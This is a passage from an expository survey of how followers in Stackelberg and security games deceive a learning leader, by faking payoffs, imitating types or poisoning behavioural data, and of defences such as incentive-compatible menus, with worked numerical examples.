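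In the example with the guard, $M$ is −1/2. The formula gives a minimum of 1/2 for each target, which is the even split.

Gan and colleagues also proved a stronger result for games in which the maximin strategy covers every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In these games the defender has only one maximin strategy, and all of the attacker's best lies lead her to play it. One of these lies is the exact zero-sum claim, with a reward of $-p^L_i$ and a penalty of $-r^L_i$ at every target. The maximin strategy gives the defender the same payoff $M$ at every target, so all targets tie under the zero-sum claim and the attacker is free to attack any of them.

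The condition seems mild, since it fails only if some target is so unimportant that the defender leaves it unguarded, or if she has enough guards to protect some target completely. When it holds, the lie works even if she considers only a few attacker types possible, as long as the fully opposed type is one of them. She would find this type hard to rule out, because one would expect an attacker to be fully opposed to her.

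### A target left unprotected

Nguyen and Xu give an example in which the exact zero-sum claim is not good enough. The defender has one guard for three targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, guarded | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender, unguarded | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Attacker, unguarded | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker, guarded | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Against an honest attacker, the defender covers each target with probability 1/3. All three are then worth 1/3 to him, and he attacks target 3, where she also gets 1/3. Her maximin strategy is $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$, which guarantees her −1/3. If he gets her to play it, he can attack the unprotected target 3 and get 1.

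But if he claims to be fully opposed to her, he can't attack target 3 without contradicting that claim. She loses nothing from an attack there, so a fully opposed attacker would gain nothing, while targets 1 and 2 would each give him 1/3. He would have to attack one of those two, and the better one, target 2, is really worth 1/3 to him, no more than he would get by being honest. He therefore changes one part of the zero-sum claim, raising the claimed reward at target 3 to 1/3. All three targets then tie, and she prefers that he attack target 3, where she gets 0.

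The attacker would do even better if target 1 were unprotected, since he would get 2. But the defender would then get −3, far below her maximin value, so no fake payoffs can bring this outcome about.

Nguyen and Xu include this adjustment in their general recipe for the best lie. They also state that making the exact zero-sum claim is optimal whenever the attacker is allowed to make it. Their own example shows that this needs an extra condition, such as the one in Gan and colleagues' stronger theorem.

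### What the defender gains from learning

The defender needs only her own payoffs to compute a maximin strategy. If she plays it without trying to learn the attacker's payoffs, he has no reason to pretend and attacks the target he truly likes best. He attacks the same target when she does try to learn them and he tells his best lie, so learning gains her nothing. Either way, her payoff is −1/2 in the game with two targets and 0 in the game with three.

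Learning can still help the defender if some attackers are honest. Nguyen and Xu point out that an attacker who really is fully opposed to her has no reason to lie, because she plays her maximin strategy against him anyway.

This result depends on the structure of security games. Nguyen and Xu show this with the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. The leader picks the row, and her payoff comes first:

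| | Opera | Basketball |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Basketball | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the follower is honest, the leader commits to the opera, which gives her 2 and him 1. Her maximin strategy is to choose the opera with probability 1/3, which guarantees her 2/3. If the follower made her play this, he would choose basketball and get 4/3. He can do better by pretending that he prefers basketball whatever she does. She then commits to basketball, which gives him 2 and her 1, more than her maximin value.

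If the follower chooses basketball, both players want the leader to choose it too. In a security game, the players never agree like this. Once the attacker has picked a target, he wants less protection there and the defender wants more, so he always pushes her down to the lowest coverage she would accept.

### When the attacker can only shade the truth

A defender often has some idea of what her targets are worth to an attacker, so he can't claim just anything. Nguyen and Xu studied two such limits. Either each claimed payoff must lie in a given interval, or the attacker can lie about only a limited number of targets.

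The game with one guard and two targets shows how much these limits can matter. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker gets nothing when the guard stops him, and she knows his two rewards to within 1/2. Target A is really worth 3 to him and B is worth 1, and his best lie is to claim 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B. She then covers A with probability 5/8, and he gets 9/8, halfway between his honest payoff of 3/4 and the 3/2 he gets from an unlimited lie. If she knows his rewards only to within 1, he can claim 2 for both targets, which leads her to split the guard evenly, so the limit no longer protects her at all. Limiting how many targets he can lie about doesn't help her in this game either, because he only has to lie about A.

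In larger games the attacker has to search for his best permitted lie. For each target, Nguyen and Xu look for the lowest coverage that a permitted claim can induce while he attacks that target. This is also his best outcome there, because his true payoff falls as the coverage rises. The resulting optimization programs contain a yes-or-no variable for each target, which records whether it ties as his best response, and products of unknowns, because the fake payoffs multiply the coverage. If each payoff has fixed upper and lower bounds, each product can be replaced with a single variable, and standard software can then solve the programs. The attacker solves two programs for each target, one for the case where the defender uses all her guards and one for the case where she fully protects some tied target, and then takes the best solution.

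Nguyen and Xu ran this method on random games with rewards between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1, averaging 250 games for each data point. The attacker clearly gained and the defender clearly lost with intervals of size 1, and both effects grew with intervals of size 2. The attacker gained more when he could lie about more targets, though each further target added less. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of targets, but games with 160 targets and intervals of size 2 still took less than eight minutes.

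Gan and colleagues tested a different limit, in which the attacker can only imitate types from a known list. They drew lists of 100 random types for games with 10 guards and 50 targets. For each list, they found the type whose manipulation reduced the defender's honest payoff by the largest share. Even in this worst case, she lost very little by ignoring manipulation. When they added the fully opposed type to every list, her loss became large, because the other types could now gain by imitating it. The defender therefore most needs to know whether she can rule out the fully opposed type.

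### Pretending to be irrational

So far the attacker has lied about what he wants. Many security applications take his payoffs as known and use past attacks to estimate how reliably he picks his best target. The US Coast Guard's patrol system PROTECT, for example, predicts attacks with a model called quantal response. In this model, the attacker attacks target $i$ with probability

$$q_i(c)=\frac{e^{\lambda u^F(c,i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u^F(c,j)}}.$$

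$\lambda$ measures the attacker's rationality. At $\lambda=0$ he picks targets at random, and when $\lambda$ is large he almost always picks the best one. The defender estimates $\lambda$ from the data and then chooses the coverage that is best for her against an attacker with that $\lambda$.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, studied a perfectly rational attacker who imitates a less rational one, both while the defender is learning and afterwards. In their example, she has one guard, and the rows show which target it protects:

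| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Guard at target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Target 1 is always better for the attacker. If he is honest, the defender always guards it, so she gets 10 and he gets 1. Now suppose he attacks both targets equally often, whatever she does, so that she learns $\lambda=0$. Guarding target 1 would give her $\tfrac12\cdot 10-\tfrac12\cdot 100=-45$, so she moves the guard to target 2 and gets −9.5. His deception raises his payoff to $\tfrac12\cdot 10-\tfrac12\cdot 1=4.5$ and lowers hers, even though she knows his payoffs exactly.

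The act reduces what he gains, because he has to keep attacking target 2 half the time. If he dropped it once the guard had moved for good, he would attack only target 1 and get 10. She would get −20, which is below even her maximin value of about −15. This guarantee protects a defender who plays her maximin strategy, or one whose attacker keeps behaving as she learned he would, but not one who has planned for random attacks and then faces a rational attacker.

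As a defense, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues have the defender choose in advance a coverage for each range of $\lambda$ she might learn. This is a simple menu, meaning an advance commitment to one outcome for each type the attacker may appear to have. The attacker knows the menu and imitates the $\lambda$ that suits him best. Within a range he always picks the highest value, because the coverage is the same throughout and a more rational attacker gets more from it.

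To build the menu, the defender considers each range in turn as the one she wants the attacker to choose. She sets the coverage for every other range to whatever hurts him most. For the chosen range, she finds the coverage that is best for her among those he prefers to what the other ranges offer. After doing this for every range, she keeps the menu that gives her the highest payoff.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues tested this in random games with 20 to 100 targets, allowing values of $\lambda$ up to 10. The attacker imitated a small $\lambda$ and gained a lot when the defender trusted the data. When she used the menu, he imitated a $\lambda$ close to 10, behaving almost as rationally as the model allowed, and she recovered much of her loss. Computing the menu took about 25 minutes with 100 targets.

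### One liar among many attackers

Park rangers who find snares usually can't tell which poacher set them, so they fit one model to all the attacks. In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and He (2020) asked how much damage a single deceptive attacker can do in this situation. All attackers have the same payoffs, which the defender knows. Most respond honestly with limited rationality $\lambda$. One is perfectly rational and distorts the data with his own attacks while the defender is learning. Once she has settled on her coverage, he stops pretending and attacks his best target.

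The attacker lowers the defender's estimate of $\lambda$ by attacking targets that are bad for him. The best-fitting $\lambda$ is the one at which the model's predicted average payoff for the attackers equals their average payoff in the data, so every attack on a poor target lowers the estimate.

Suppose the defender collects her data in the earlier game with targets A and B while splitting the guard evenly. An attack on A is worth 1.5 and an attack on B 0.5. Because these values differ by 1, the best-fitting $\lambda$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of attacks on A to attacks on B. If the honest attackers attack A 37 times and B 13 times, the estimate is 1.05. It rises to 1.29 if the rational attacker honestly adds ten attacks on A, while it falls to 0.48 if he instead adds ten attacks on B.

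The distortion hardly matters in this game, because she would cover A with probability of about 0.63 under either of the last two estimates. It harms her far more when the best coverage depends strongly on $\lambda$, as in the game where she can lose 100.

To find his best distortion in a large game, the attacker has to solve three nested problems, in which he chooses his attacks, the defender fits $\lambda$ to the data, and she then chooses her coverage. Nguyen, Sinha and He treat the numbers of attacks as continuous, compute how the attacker's final payoff changes with each number, and adjust the numbers step by step to raise it. Their experiments used five random coverages, with 50 honest attacks against each, and averaged results over more than 3,000 games for each data point.

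In games with 40 targets, the deceiver gained substantially by lying, and the defender lost substantially. Her estimate of $\lambda$ became very small, although a rational attacker should have raised it. Her losses grew quickly as the deceiver made a larger share of the attacks. They were also greater when the other attackers were close to random, since their attacks then did less to keep her estimate from falling.

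Nguyen, Sinha and He proposed no defense, but *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021) does. Its defender knows what share of the attacks comes from the deceiver, and she works out which values of $\lambda$ the honest attackers could have. Suppose that in the example above she sees 37 attacks on A and 23 on B and knows that ten of the 60 are deceptive. The honest attackers' $\lambda$ must then lie between 0.16, its value if all ten were on A, and 1.05, its value if all ten were on B.

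Butler and colleagues also use the fact that the deceiver acts in his own interest. For any guess at the true $\lambda$, the defender can work out the deceiver's best distortion and the estimate it would produce. They proved that this estimate never falls as the true $\lambda$ rises, so all the guesses that lead to the estimate she observes form a single interval, and she can find both ends by binary search. If she has seen only a few attacks, chance may have distorted the data as well, so she repeats the search for many simulated random draws and takes an interval wide enough to include all the results.

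Finally, she chooses the coverage that does best in the worst case over this interval. She also includes the deceiver in this calculation as a rational attacker, weighted to reflect his share of the attacks.

Butler and colleagues averaged the results of more than 200 games for each data point. As the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, the defender's payoff fell steeply without the defense and much more gently with it. The defense also made the deceiver do worse as his share grew, because the defender planned more and more for a rational attacker. Calculating the final coverage took less than ten minutes for 500 targets, but searching for the interval was far slower and reached a limit of 100 minutes in much smaller games.

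This defense assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender. Butler and colleagues justify this with evidence that people in games rarely reason more than a few steps ahead. That may well be true of many poachers, but an attacker who knew about the defense could choose a different distortion, and the defender's interval might then miss the true $\lambda$. The menu of Nguyen, Vu and colleagues avoids this weakness because it assumes that the attacker knows how the defender will respond. However, it handles only a single attacker who keeps up the deception, and it gives no protection against one who stops pretending.

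### Manipulation over several steps

In the models so far, the defender learns once and then keeps to her plan. In practice, rangers may update their patrols every season, and each attack affects all the later ones. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who hides his type from a defender over a fixed number of rounds, while she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

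Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, considered a defender who instead fits a model of the attacker's behavior. The game lasts four or eight steps. At each step, she fits the model to all past attacks and chooses a new coverage, and then the attacker launches up to 50 attacks. He plans the whole sequence to maximize his total payoff, so any payoff he gives up to mislead her now counts against him.

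Manipulation still raised the attacker's payoff. In games with 12 targets and four steps, he averaged 1.03 per step if he knew that the defender used quantal response, compared with 0.03 without manipulation. This comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the 0.03 figure assumes a defender who already plays her equilibrium strategy and has nothing to learn.

With eight steps, the attacker's average payoff per step was lower than with four. He has to keep giving up payoff to mislead the defender, and his later attacks have less influence because she has already collected so much data. Nguyen and Sinha leave designing a defense to future work, but this result suggests that a defender who keeps all her old data becomes harder to mislead over time.

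His gain also depended heavily on knowing how she learns. Nguyen and Sinha repeated the experiment with an attacker who planned for quantal response while the defender used another model. He averaged 0.41 per step against SUQR, which predicts attacks from a weighted sum of a target's features, and 0.20 against SHARP, a more complex model that also allows for people's distorted sense of probability. Both are well above 0.03, so a rough idea of her method was enough to make lying worthwhile. But when he planned for SHARP and she used plain quantal response, he did worse in the 12-target games than if he had not manipulated her. An attacker who doesn't know her model is therefore safer planning for a simple one.

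## Learning to manipulate without knowing the leader's payoffs

So far we have assumed that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. If he doesn't know them, he can't compute her maximin value $M$, so he can't tell which outcomes are inducible. In their paper on learning to manipulate, Chen and colleagues proved that he can still find his best lie by claiming many different payoffs and watching how she commits in response.

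### Asking with fake payoffs

The follower might, for example, open new accounts on an online service and report different payoffs from each one. The leader treats each account as a different person and commits to her best strategy against the payoffs it reports. Chen and colleagues model this as an equilibrium oracle. The follower submits a fake payoff table, a leader strategy $x$ and an action $j$, and learns only whether $(x,j)$ is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium under his fake payoffs and the leader's true ones.

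In the earlier two-by-two game, column 1 is better for the follower in both rows. When the follower plays column 1, the leader gets 2 in row 1 and 0 in row 2. When he plays column 2, she gets 0 in row 1 and 1 in row 2. But now the follower doesn't know the leader's payoffs.

The follower starts by finding the leader's best row against each column. He claims that column 1 always gives him a payoff of 0 and column 2 always gives him −1, so that he would play column 1 whatever she did. Then he asks whether each row forms an equilibrium with column 1. Row 1 does and row 2 does not, so row 1 is her best row against column 1. In the same way, he finds that row 2 is her best row against column 2.

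As before, the follower wants her to play row 2 as often as possible while he plays column 1, but now he has to find out how far he can push her. Let $x$ be the probability of row 1. He claims that column 1 pays him $t-x$ and column 2 pays him 0, so that he switches from column 1 to column 2 at $x=t$. He then asks whether $x=t$ with column 1 is an equilibrium:

| $t$ | Her payoff from column 1 at $x=t$ | Her best payoff from column 2 | Answer |
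|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | yes |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | no |
| 3/8 | 3/4 | 5/8 | yes |
| 5/16 | 5/8 | 11/16 | no |

The follower sees only $t$ and the answers. The answers change at $t=1/3$, where both columns give the leader 2/3, her maximin value. He can get as close to 1/3 as he likes by repeated halving, or find it exactly with a standard search through fractions, simplest first. He can then tell the same best lie as a fully informed follower, which is worth 7/3 to him. He still doesn't know her payoffs, because doubling all four of them or adding 5 to each would have led to the same answers.

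### The direction in which her payoff rises

When the leader has only two rows, knowing the better one is enough to know which way her payoff rises. With three or more, the follower also has to learn how quickly her payoff falls as she moves from her best row toward each of the others. Consider this game, in which he again knows only his own payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |
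| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower is honest, he always plays column 1, so the leader commits to row 3 and gets 4 while he gets 1.

He learns from queries like those above that row 3 is her best row against column 1. He then claims that his payoffs in column 1 are $g_1$ in row 1, $g_2$ in row 2 and −1 in row 3, and that his payoff in column 2 is always 0. To match these claims, he plays column 2 when she puts enough probability on row 3, and column 1 otherwise. Her strategies form a triangle with one row at each corner, and the boundary between his two responses is a straight line across it. The line runs from a mix of rows 1 and 3, with probability $1/(1+g_1)$ on row 1, to a mix of rows 2 and 3, with probability $1/(1+g_2)$ on row 2.

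Suppose he starts with $g_1=g_2=1$, so that both ends are even mixtures. With column 1, the mixture of rows 2 and 3 gives her 3 and the mixture of rows 1 and 3 gives her only 2. When he asks about both, he learns that only the mixture of rows 2 and 3 is an equilibrium, so he raises $g_1$, which moves the mixture of rows 1 and 3 closer to row 3. At $g_1=3$ that mixture puts probability 1/4 on row 1 and also gives her 3, so both ends are equilibria. If he raises $g_1$ too far, the mixture of rows 2 and 3 stops being an equilibrium, so he can find the right value by binary search.

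The boundary now runs along a line on which column 1 gives her the same payoff everywhere. Moving probability 1/4 from row 3 to row 1 costs her as much as moving 1/2 from row 3 to row 2. The follower can therefore write her payoff from column 1 as

$$u^L(x,1)=\gamma\,(-4x_1-2x_2)+\beta,$$

with an unknown positive $\gamma$ and an unknown $\beta$. (They are really 1 and 4.) In larger games the boundary has one such corner point for each row that is worse than her best one. Chen and colleagues proved that he can adjust the claims one at a time, making a further corner an equilibrium without losing the earlier ones.

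This works only if the follower's other actions can hold the leader below her best payoff from column 1. Otherwise she would ignore the boundary. Chen and colleagues call fake payoffs that hold her below that payoff a cover, and a cover may need several actions. If a column has no cover, her best payoff from it is exactly $M$. The follower then doesn't need to learn that column's direction, because he can hold her to $M$ by playing it alone. Column 2 has no cover here, because it always gives her 1 and column 1 can't push her lower when she can answer it with row 3.

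### Comparing payoffs across columns

In the two-by-two game, neither column limits the leader to $M$ by itself, so the follower needs both. To find a set of columns that together limit her to $M$ in general, he has to compare her payoffs across columns, but he knows each column only up to its own $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$. This is like converting between two thermometers with unknown scales, which requires reading the same two temperatures on both.

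The search for $t=1/3$ gave him one such match, when he moved the boundary between the two columns until both were equilibrium responses, at which point they gave her the same payoff. To get a second match at a lower payoff, he shrinks the regions where he plays the two columns, fills the gap with other actions that give her less, and then adjusts the boundaries until both columns are equilibrium responses again. The simplest regions may not fit any payoff table, a problem that also arose in the earlier three-by-three game, so Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate construction that always does. If no other actions can fill the gap, as in the two-by-two game, the two columns already hold her to $M$ and he needs no second match.

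After matching the columns, the follower can build a surrogate for the leader's payoff table with every useful column on the same scale. A column is useless as a threat if it never gives the leader less than the lowest of her best payoffs across the columns, and he fills each such column with a large number. From the surrogate he computes a maximin strategy $x^*$ and a set $J$ of columns that together hold her payoff to $M$.

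### From the surrogate to the best lie

The follower can now test whether any outcome is inducible. Suppose he wants the leader to play $y$ while he plays $k$. Let $a_\ell$ be the direction he has learned for column $\ell$, such as $(-4,-2,0)$ for column 1 above. He builds a new surrogate in which zero marks the payoffs that matter:

$$\tilde u^L(x,\ell)=\begin{cases}a_k\cdot x-a_k\cdot y & \text{if } \ell=k,\\[2pt] a_\ell\cdot x-a_\ell\cdot x^* & \text{if } \ell\in J \text{ and } \ell\ne k,\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

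In the surrogate table, column $k$ is positive exactly where her real payoff exceeds what the target gives her, and the other columns in $J$ are positive exactly where her real payoff exceeds $M$. For a column whose direction he couldn't learn, he can use a vector with 1 for her best rows and 0 for the rest. He treats this table as her real one, uses the method of Birmpas and colleagues to compute fake payoffs that induce the target, and submits them to the oracle. If no such payoffs exist for the surrogate, he can submit anything.

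The answer is yes exactly when the target is inducible in the real game. Suppose the target gives the leader at least $M$ in the real game. No commitment can give her a positive payoff in every column of the surrogate, because she would then get more than $M$ from every column in $J$. The surrogate's maximin value is therefore at most 0. The target is worth 0 in the surrogate, so it is inducible there. Under the fake payoffs that induce it, no commitment gives her more than 0 in the surrogate. In the real game, each commitment therefore gives her at most $M$ or at most what the target gives her, so the target is an equilibrium there too.

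With this test the follower can solve the linear program from the fully informed case. The condition that column $j$ gives her at least $M$ becomes $a_j\cdot x\ge d_j$, and he finds $d_j$ by binary search, testing one outcome at a time. In the three-row game he finds $d_1=-3$ and solves

$$\max_x\; 4x_1+2x_2+x_3\quad\text{subject to}\quad 4x_1+2x_2\le 3.$$

In the follower's best outcome, the leader plays row 1 with probability 3/4 and row 3 with probability 1/4. To induce it, he claims that column 1 pays him 1, −1 and −3 in the three rows and that column 2 pays him 0. His true payoff rises from 1 to 3.25, and hers falls from 4 to 1.

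Chen and colleagues proved that the whole procedure's running time and number of queries are polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the leader's payoffs. They contrast this with Peng and colleagues' result that a leader may need exponentially many trials to learn a follower's responses. The follower's task is easier because each of his queries reveals the result of an optimization over all the leader's commitments, whereas each of her trials reveals only his response to one commitment.

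### What the result rests on

A polynomial number of queries can still take a very long time. If the leader asks for payoffs directly, each query takes one report. If she has to infer them from behavior, the follower must act according to each set of fake payoffs until she has learned it, which in the worst case takes exponentially many rounds. The method is therefore a much greater threat to an online platform than to a park ranger, although Chen and colleagues mention both.

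Chen and colleagues also assume that a follower can create new identities quickly and without detection. A platform that ties accounts to a verified person or charges for each one would prevent most of his queries. The leader must have the same payoffs toward every identity, or what the follower learns from one won't apply to the next.

The method also requires the leader to take every report at face value and optimize against it. If she instead plays her maximin strategy against everyone, followers learn nothing from her commitments about how she would respond to other reports, but she gives up the benefit of learning from honest followers.

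Assuming an oracle also hides a difficulty with ties. In the three-row game at $g_1=3$, the oracle confirms that both ends of the boundary are equilibria, but a real leader would make only one commitment. The follower could still narrow down the value, because she would switch from one end to the other as $g_1$ passed 3. But he could not confirm that the two payoffs are exactly equal, and the later steps need exact values. Bulinski and colleagues proved that for any fixed follower payoffs, almost every leader has only one best commitment. Their result doesn't help here, because this follower tailors his claimed payoffs to the leader's so that she has more than one. Chen and colleagues leave open whether he can find even a nearly optimal lie when the leader picks the equilibrium.

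### Learning and manipulating in the same rounds

In the work of Chen and colleagues, the follower finishes probing before he starts to profit. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, let both players learn from noisy payoffs as they play. In each round the leader picks a single action, and the follower sees it and responds. She doesn't try to infer his payoffs and only keeps track of how much each of her own actions has earned. Their example has these average payoffs:

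| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Row 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always plays column 1, so the leader learns that row 1 earns her more and settles on it, giving him 0.1. If the follower instead answers row 1 with column 2, row 1 earns her only 0.1. She then settles on row 2, where he plays column 1 and gets 1. The lie lowers his payoff by only 0.05 each time she tries row 1.

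A follower who knows both players' payoffs can find his best manipulation with a short procedure. He targets the outcome he likes best and plans to answer every other row with the response that is worst for the leader. If some other row would still earn her at least as much as the target, he tries his next favorite outcome. The shape of his response regions doesn't limit him, because any set of responses to unmixed rows is consistent with some payoffs.

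If the follower has to learn the payoffs but sees noisy samples of both players' rewards, Yu and Chen have him use optimistic estimates of his own payoffs and pessimistic estimates of the leader's. They proved that play converges to his best manipulation. Against one of the two learning rules they give the leader, the number of rounds he spends on other strategies grows only logarithmically with the length of the game. In simulations with five actions per player, manipulation earned him about 0.2 to 0.3 more per round than honest responses, with all payoffs between 0 and 1.

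Yu and Chen conclude that a follower who sees only his own rewards does best to respond honestly, since he can't know which answers would influence the leader. This is too strong, because he still sees her actions. In the example, he could answer row 1 with column 2 for a while and watch whether she drifts to row 2. The follower in Chen and colleagues' paper starts out knowing no more about her payoffs, and learns them from her behavior.

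Even an honest follower who is still learning can mislead the leader. Yu and Chen studied the case where both players use UCB, a standard method that picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. His early mistakes can make her best row look bad, so she may abandon it. Her regret, meaning her total loss compared with what she would have obtained had she known his payoffs, can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Making her explore more fixes this. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, found a more general problem. If both players measure themselves against their Stackelberg equilibrium payoffs, then in the worst case at least one of them has regret that grows this fast. They designed algorithms that keep both players' regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, but only against a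 weaker benchmark that allows for small mistakes by the other player.

A leader who knows that the follower is learning can try to steer him toward the outcome she wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) examines whether she can do this without knowing his payoffs. It assumes that he uses some no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns him at least as much on average as his best fixed action. That assumption isn't enough, even if she knows that his payoffs are one of two possible tables. Whatever method she uses, there is a no-regret algorithm that makes her lose a constant amount per round under one of the tables. She can succeed if she knows more about how he updates his strategy, for instance if he has two actions and every update raises his payoff. The follower of Chen and colleagues has this kind of knowledge about the leader, since he knows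 that she optimizes exactly against each report.

A leader can also manipulate a follower who is learning. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a class of games in which a leader gets strictly more than her strong Stackelberg payoff against a follower who learns by UCB. She determines which rewards he sees through her choice of actions, without tampering with the rewards themselves.

*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) describes another way to deceive while learning, in games where both players move at once. Each player makes small random changes to its action and adjusts according to the costs that follow. The deceiver receives a leaked, noisy signal of the victim's random changes and adds matching changes to its own action. The victim then confuses the effects of the two players' changes, which biases its estimate, and play settles near a different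 equilibrium. The deceiver still estimates its own costs correctly, and play converges as fast as it would without deception. Whether the new equilibrium is better for the deceiver depends on the game. The victim could prevent the bias by masking its random changes with extra noise, so that the leaked signal no longer matches them.

When the follower knows the leader's learning rule from the start, his manipulation may even benefit her. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a repeated game with quadratic costs in which the leader estimates a number that only the follower knows. In one example, the leader's estimation method is biased, and the follower's manipulation partly corrects the bias and lowers her regret.

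## Menus that anticipate the lie when the likelihood of each type is known

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan and colleagues have the leader commit to a menu with one outcome for each apparent type, and the follower sees this menu before he decides which type to imitate, whereas until now she has mostly treated his apparent type as his true one and played her best commitment against it. She can run the same learning algorithm as before, because only her use of its output changes.

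To write a good menu, the leader needs a finite list of the follower's possible types and the probability of each. The follower can imitate only types on the list, which limits him much more than in general games where he could claim any payoffs.

For each type $\theta$, the menu names a commitment $x^\theta$ and a follower action $j^\theta$, which must be one of that type's best responses to $x^\theta$. A follower of true type $\theta$ imitates whichever type $\beta$ gives him the highest true payoff $u^F_\theta(x^\beta,j^\beta)$. If several are equally good for him, he picks the one the leader prefers. He keeps up the act to the end, so he plays $j^\beta$ even if another action would now suit him better. If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of type $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ is the type he imitates, the leader's average payoff is

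$$\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\,u^L\bigl(x^{\hat\theta},j^{\hat\theta}\bigr).$$

### Two kinds of poacher

In the main example, rangers can patrol only one of two areas, and a poacher picks one to attack. His payoffs change during the year with the black-market prices of wildlife products, so that he is of type A half the time and of type B the other half. The rangers could estimate these probabilities from past prices. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then type A's, then type B's:

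| | Attack on area 1 | Attack on area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol in area 1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| Patrol in area 2 | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Let $x$ be the probability that the rangers patrol area 1. Type A gets $3-4x$ from attacking area 1 and $\tfrac43x-1$ from attacking area 2. The two payoffs are equal at $x=3/4$, which is the defender's best commitment against him. He then attacks area 1, and she gets 1/2. Type B values the areas equally, so her best commitment against him is to split her patrols evenly, which gives her 0 when he attacks area 1.

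If poachers were honest, a single trial at $x=3/5$ would be enough to tell the types apart, because type A would attack area 1 and type B would attack area 2. The defender would then average 0.25.

But type A gets only 0 if he is honest. If he imitates type B, the defender splits her patrols evenly and he attacks area 1. He then gets $\tfrac12\cdot(-1)+\tfrac12\cdot3=1$ and she gets 0. Type B has no reason to lie, because imitating type A would lower his payoff from 0 to −1/2. Every poacher therefore behaves like type B, and a defender who trusts what she learns averages 0.

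She could also play the single strategy that does best on average when each type responds as he likes. Economists call this a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. In this example, that strategy is the even split, which leads both types to attack area 1 and also gives her 0.

The best menu differs from the naive plan in one detail. The defender still uses $x=3/4$ for type A and the even split for type B, but a poacher who appears to be type B now has to attack area 2. She can bring this about by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type B then strictly prefers area 2, so anyone imitating him has to go there too. Type A would get $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13-\tfrac12=-\tfrac13$ from this, which is worse than the 0 he gets by being honest. (Gan and colleagues print −1 for this payoff, but the conclusion is the same.)

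| | Her payoff from type A | Her payoff from type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest poachers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Trusting what she learns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One strategy for both types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties in the leader's favor, which makes lying attractive here. If the defender instead breaks the tie with type B against herself, she loses 0.005 on type B and gains 0.5 on type A. She can't avoid the loss, because if type B's menu entry let him attack area 1, she could patrol that area at most half the time, and type A could get at least 1 by imitating type B.

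The menu gives the defender a higher average payoff than the even split as long as type A's probability is above about 1 percent. But she has to stick to it even after a poacher has shown himself to be type B, when she could gain 0.005 by steering him back to area 1. If poachers expected her to do that, type A would go back to imitating type B.

### Menus that leave no reason to lie

A menu is incentive compatible if no type gains by appearing to be another:

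$$u^F_\theta(x^\theta,j^\theta)\ge u^F_\theta(x^\beta,j^\beta)\quad\text{for all types }\theta\text{ and }\beta.$$

The poaching menu meets this condition. Gan and colleagues proved that such a menu always exists and that the best one is at least as good for the leader as the best single strategy. For the proof, take the best single strategy $x$ and let $j^\theta$ be type $\theta$'s best response to it. Consider the menu that commits to $x$ for every type and names $j^\theta$ as the action for type $\theta$. A follower who imitates type $\beta$ still faces $x$ but has to play $j^\beta$, which can't be better for him than his own best response. He therefore gains nothing by lying, and the leader gets what the single strategy would have given her.

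The leader's average payoff also has an upper limit. Under an incentive-compatible menu, each type plays one of his own best responses, so she can't get more from him than her best commitment against an honest follower of that type would give her. In the poaching example, her average must therefore lie between 0 and 0.25, and the menu brings it very close to 0.25.

The condition doesn't involve the probabilities. If the leader misjudges how common each type is, she may not choose the best menu, but her mistake won't give any follower a reason to lie.

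The leader can do far worse by trusting what she learns than by learning nothing. In this example, each cell again lists her payoff, then type A's and type B's. The types are equally likely, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0.8, 1 | $\varepsilon$, 1, 0.8 |

Type A always prefers column 2 and type B always prefers column 1. A trusting leader plays row 2 against type A, which gives her $\varepsilon$, and row 1 against type B, which would give her 1. But type B gets only 0.2 if he is honest and 0.8 if he imitates type A, so she gets $\varepsilon$ from both types. If she committed to row 1 for both, type B would get nothing by imitating type A, so he would be honest and she would average 0.5. The ratio of 0.5 to $\varepsilon$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

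### When the leader gains from a lie

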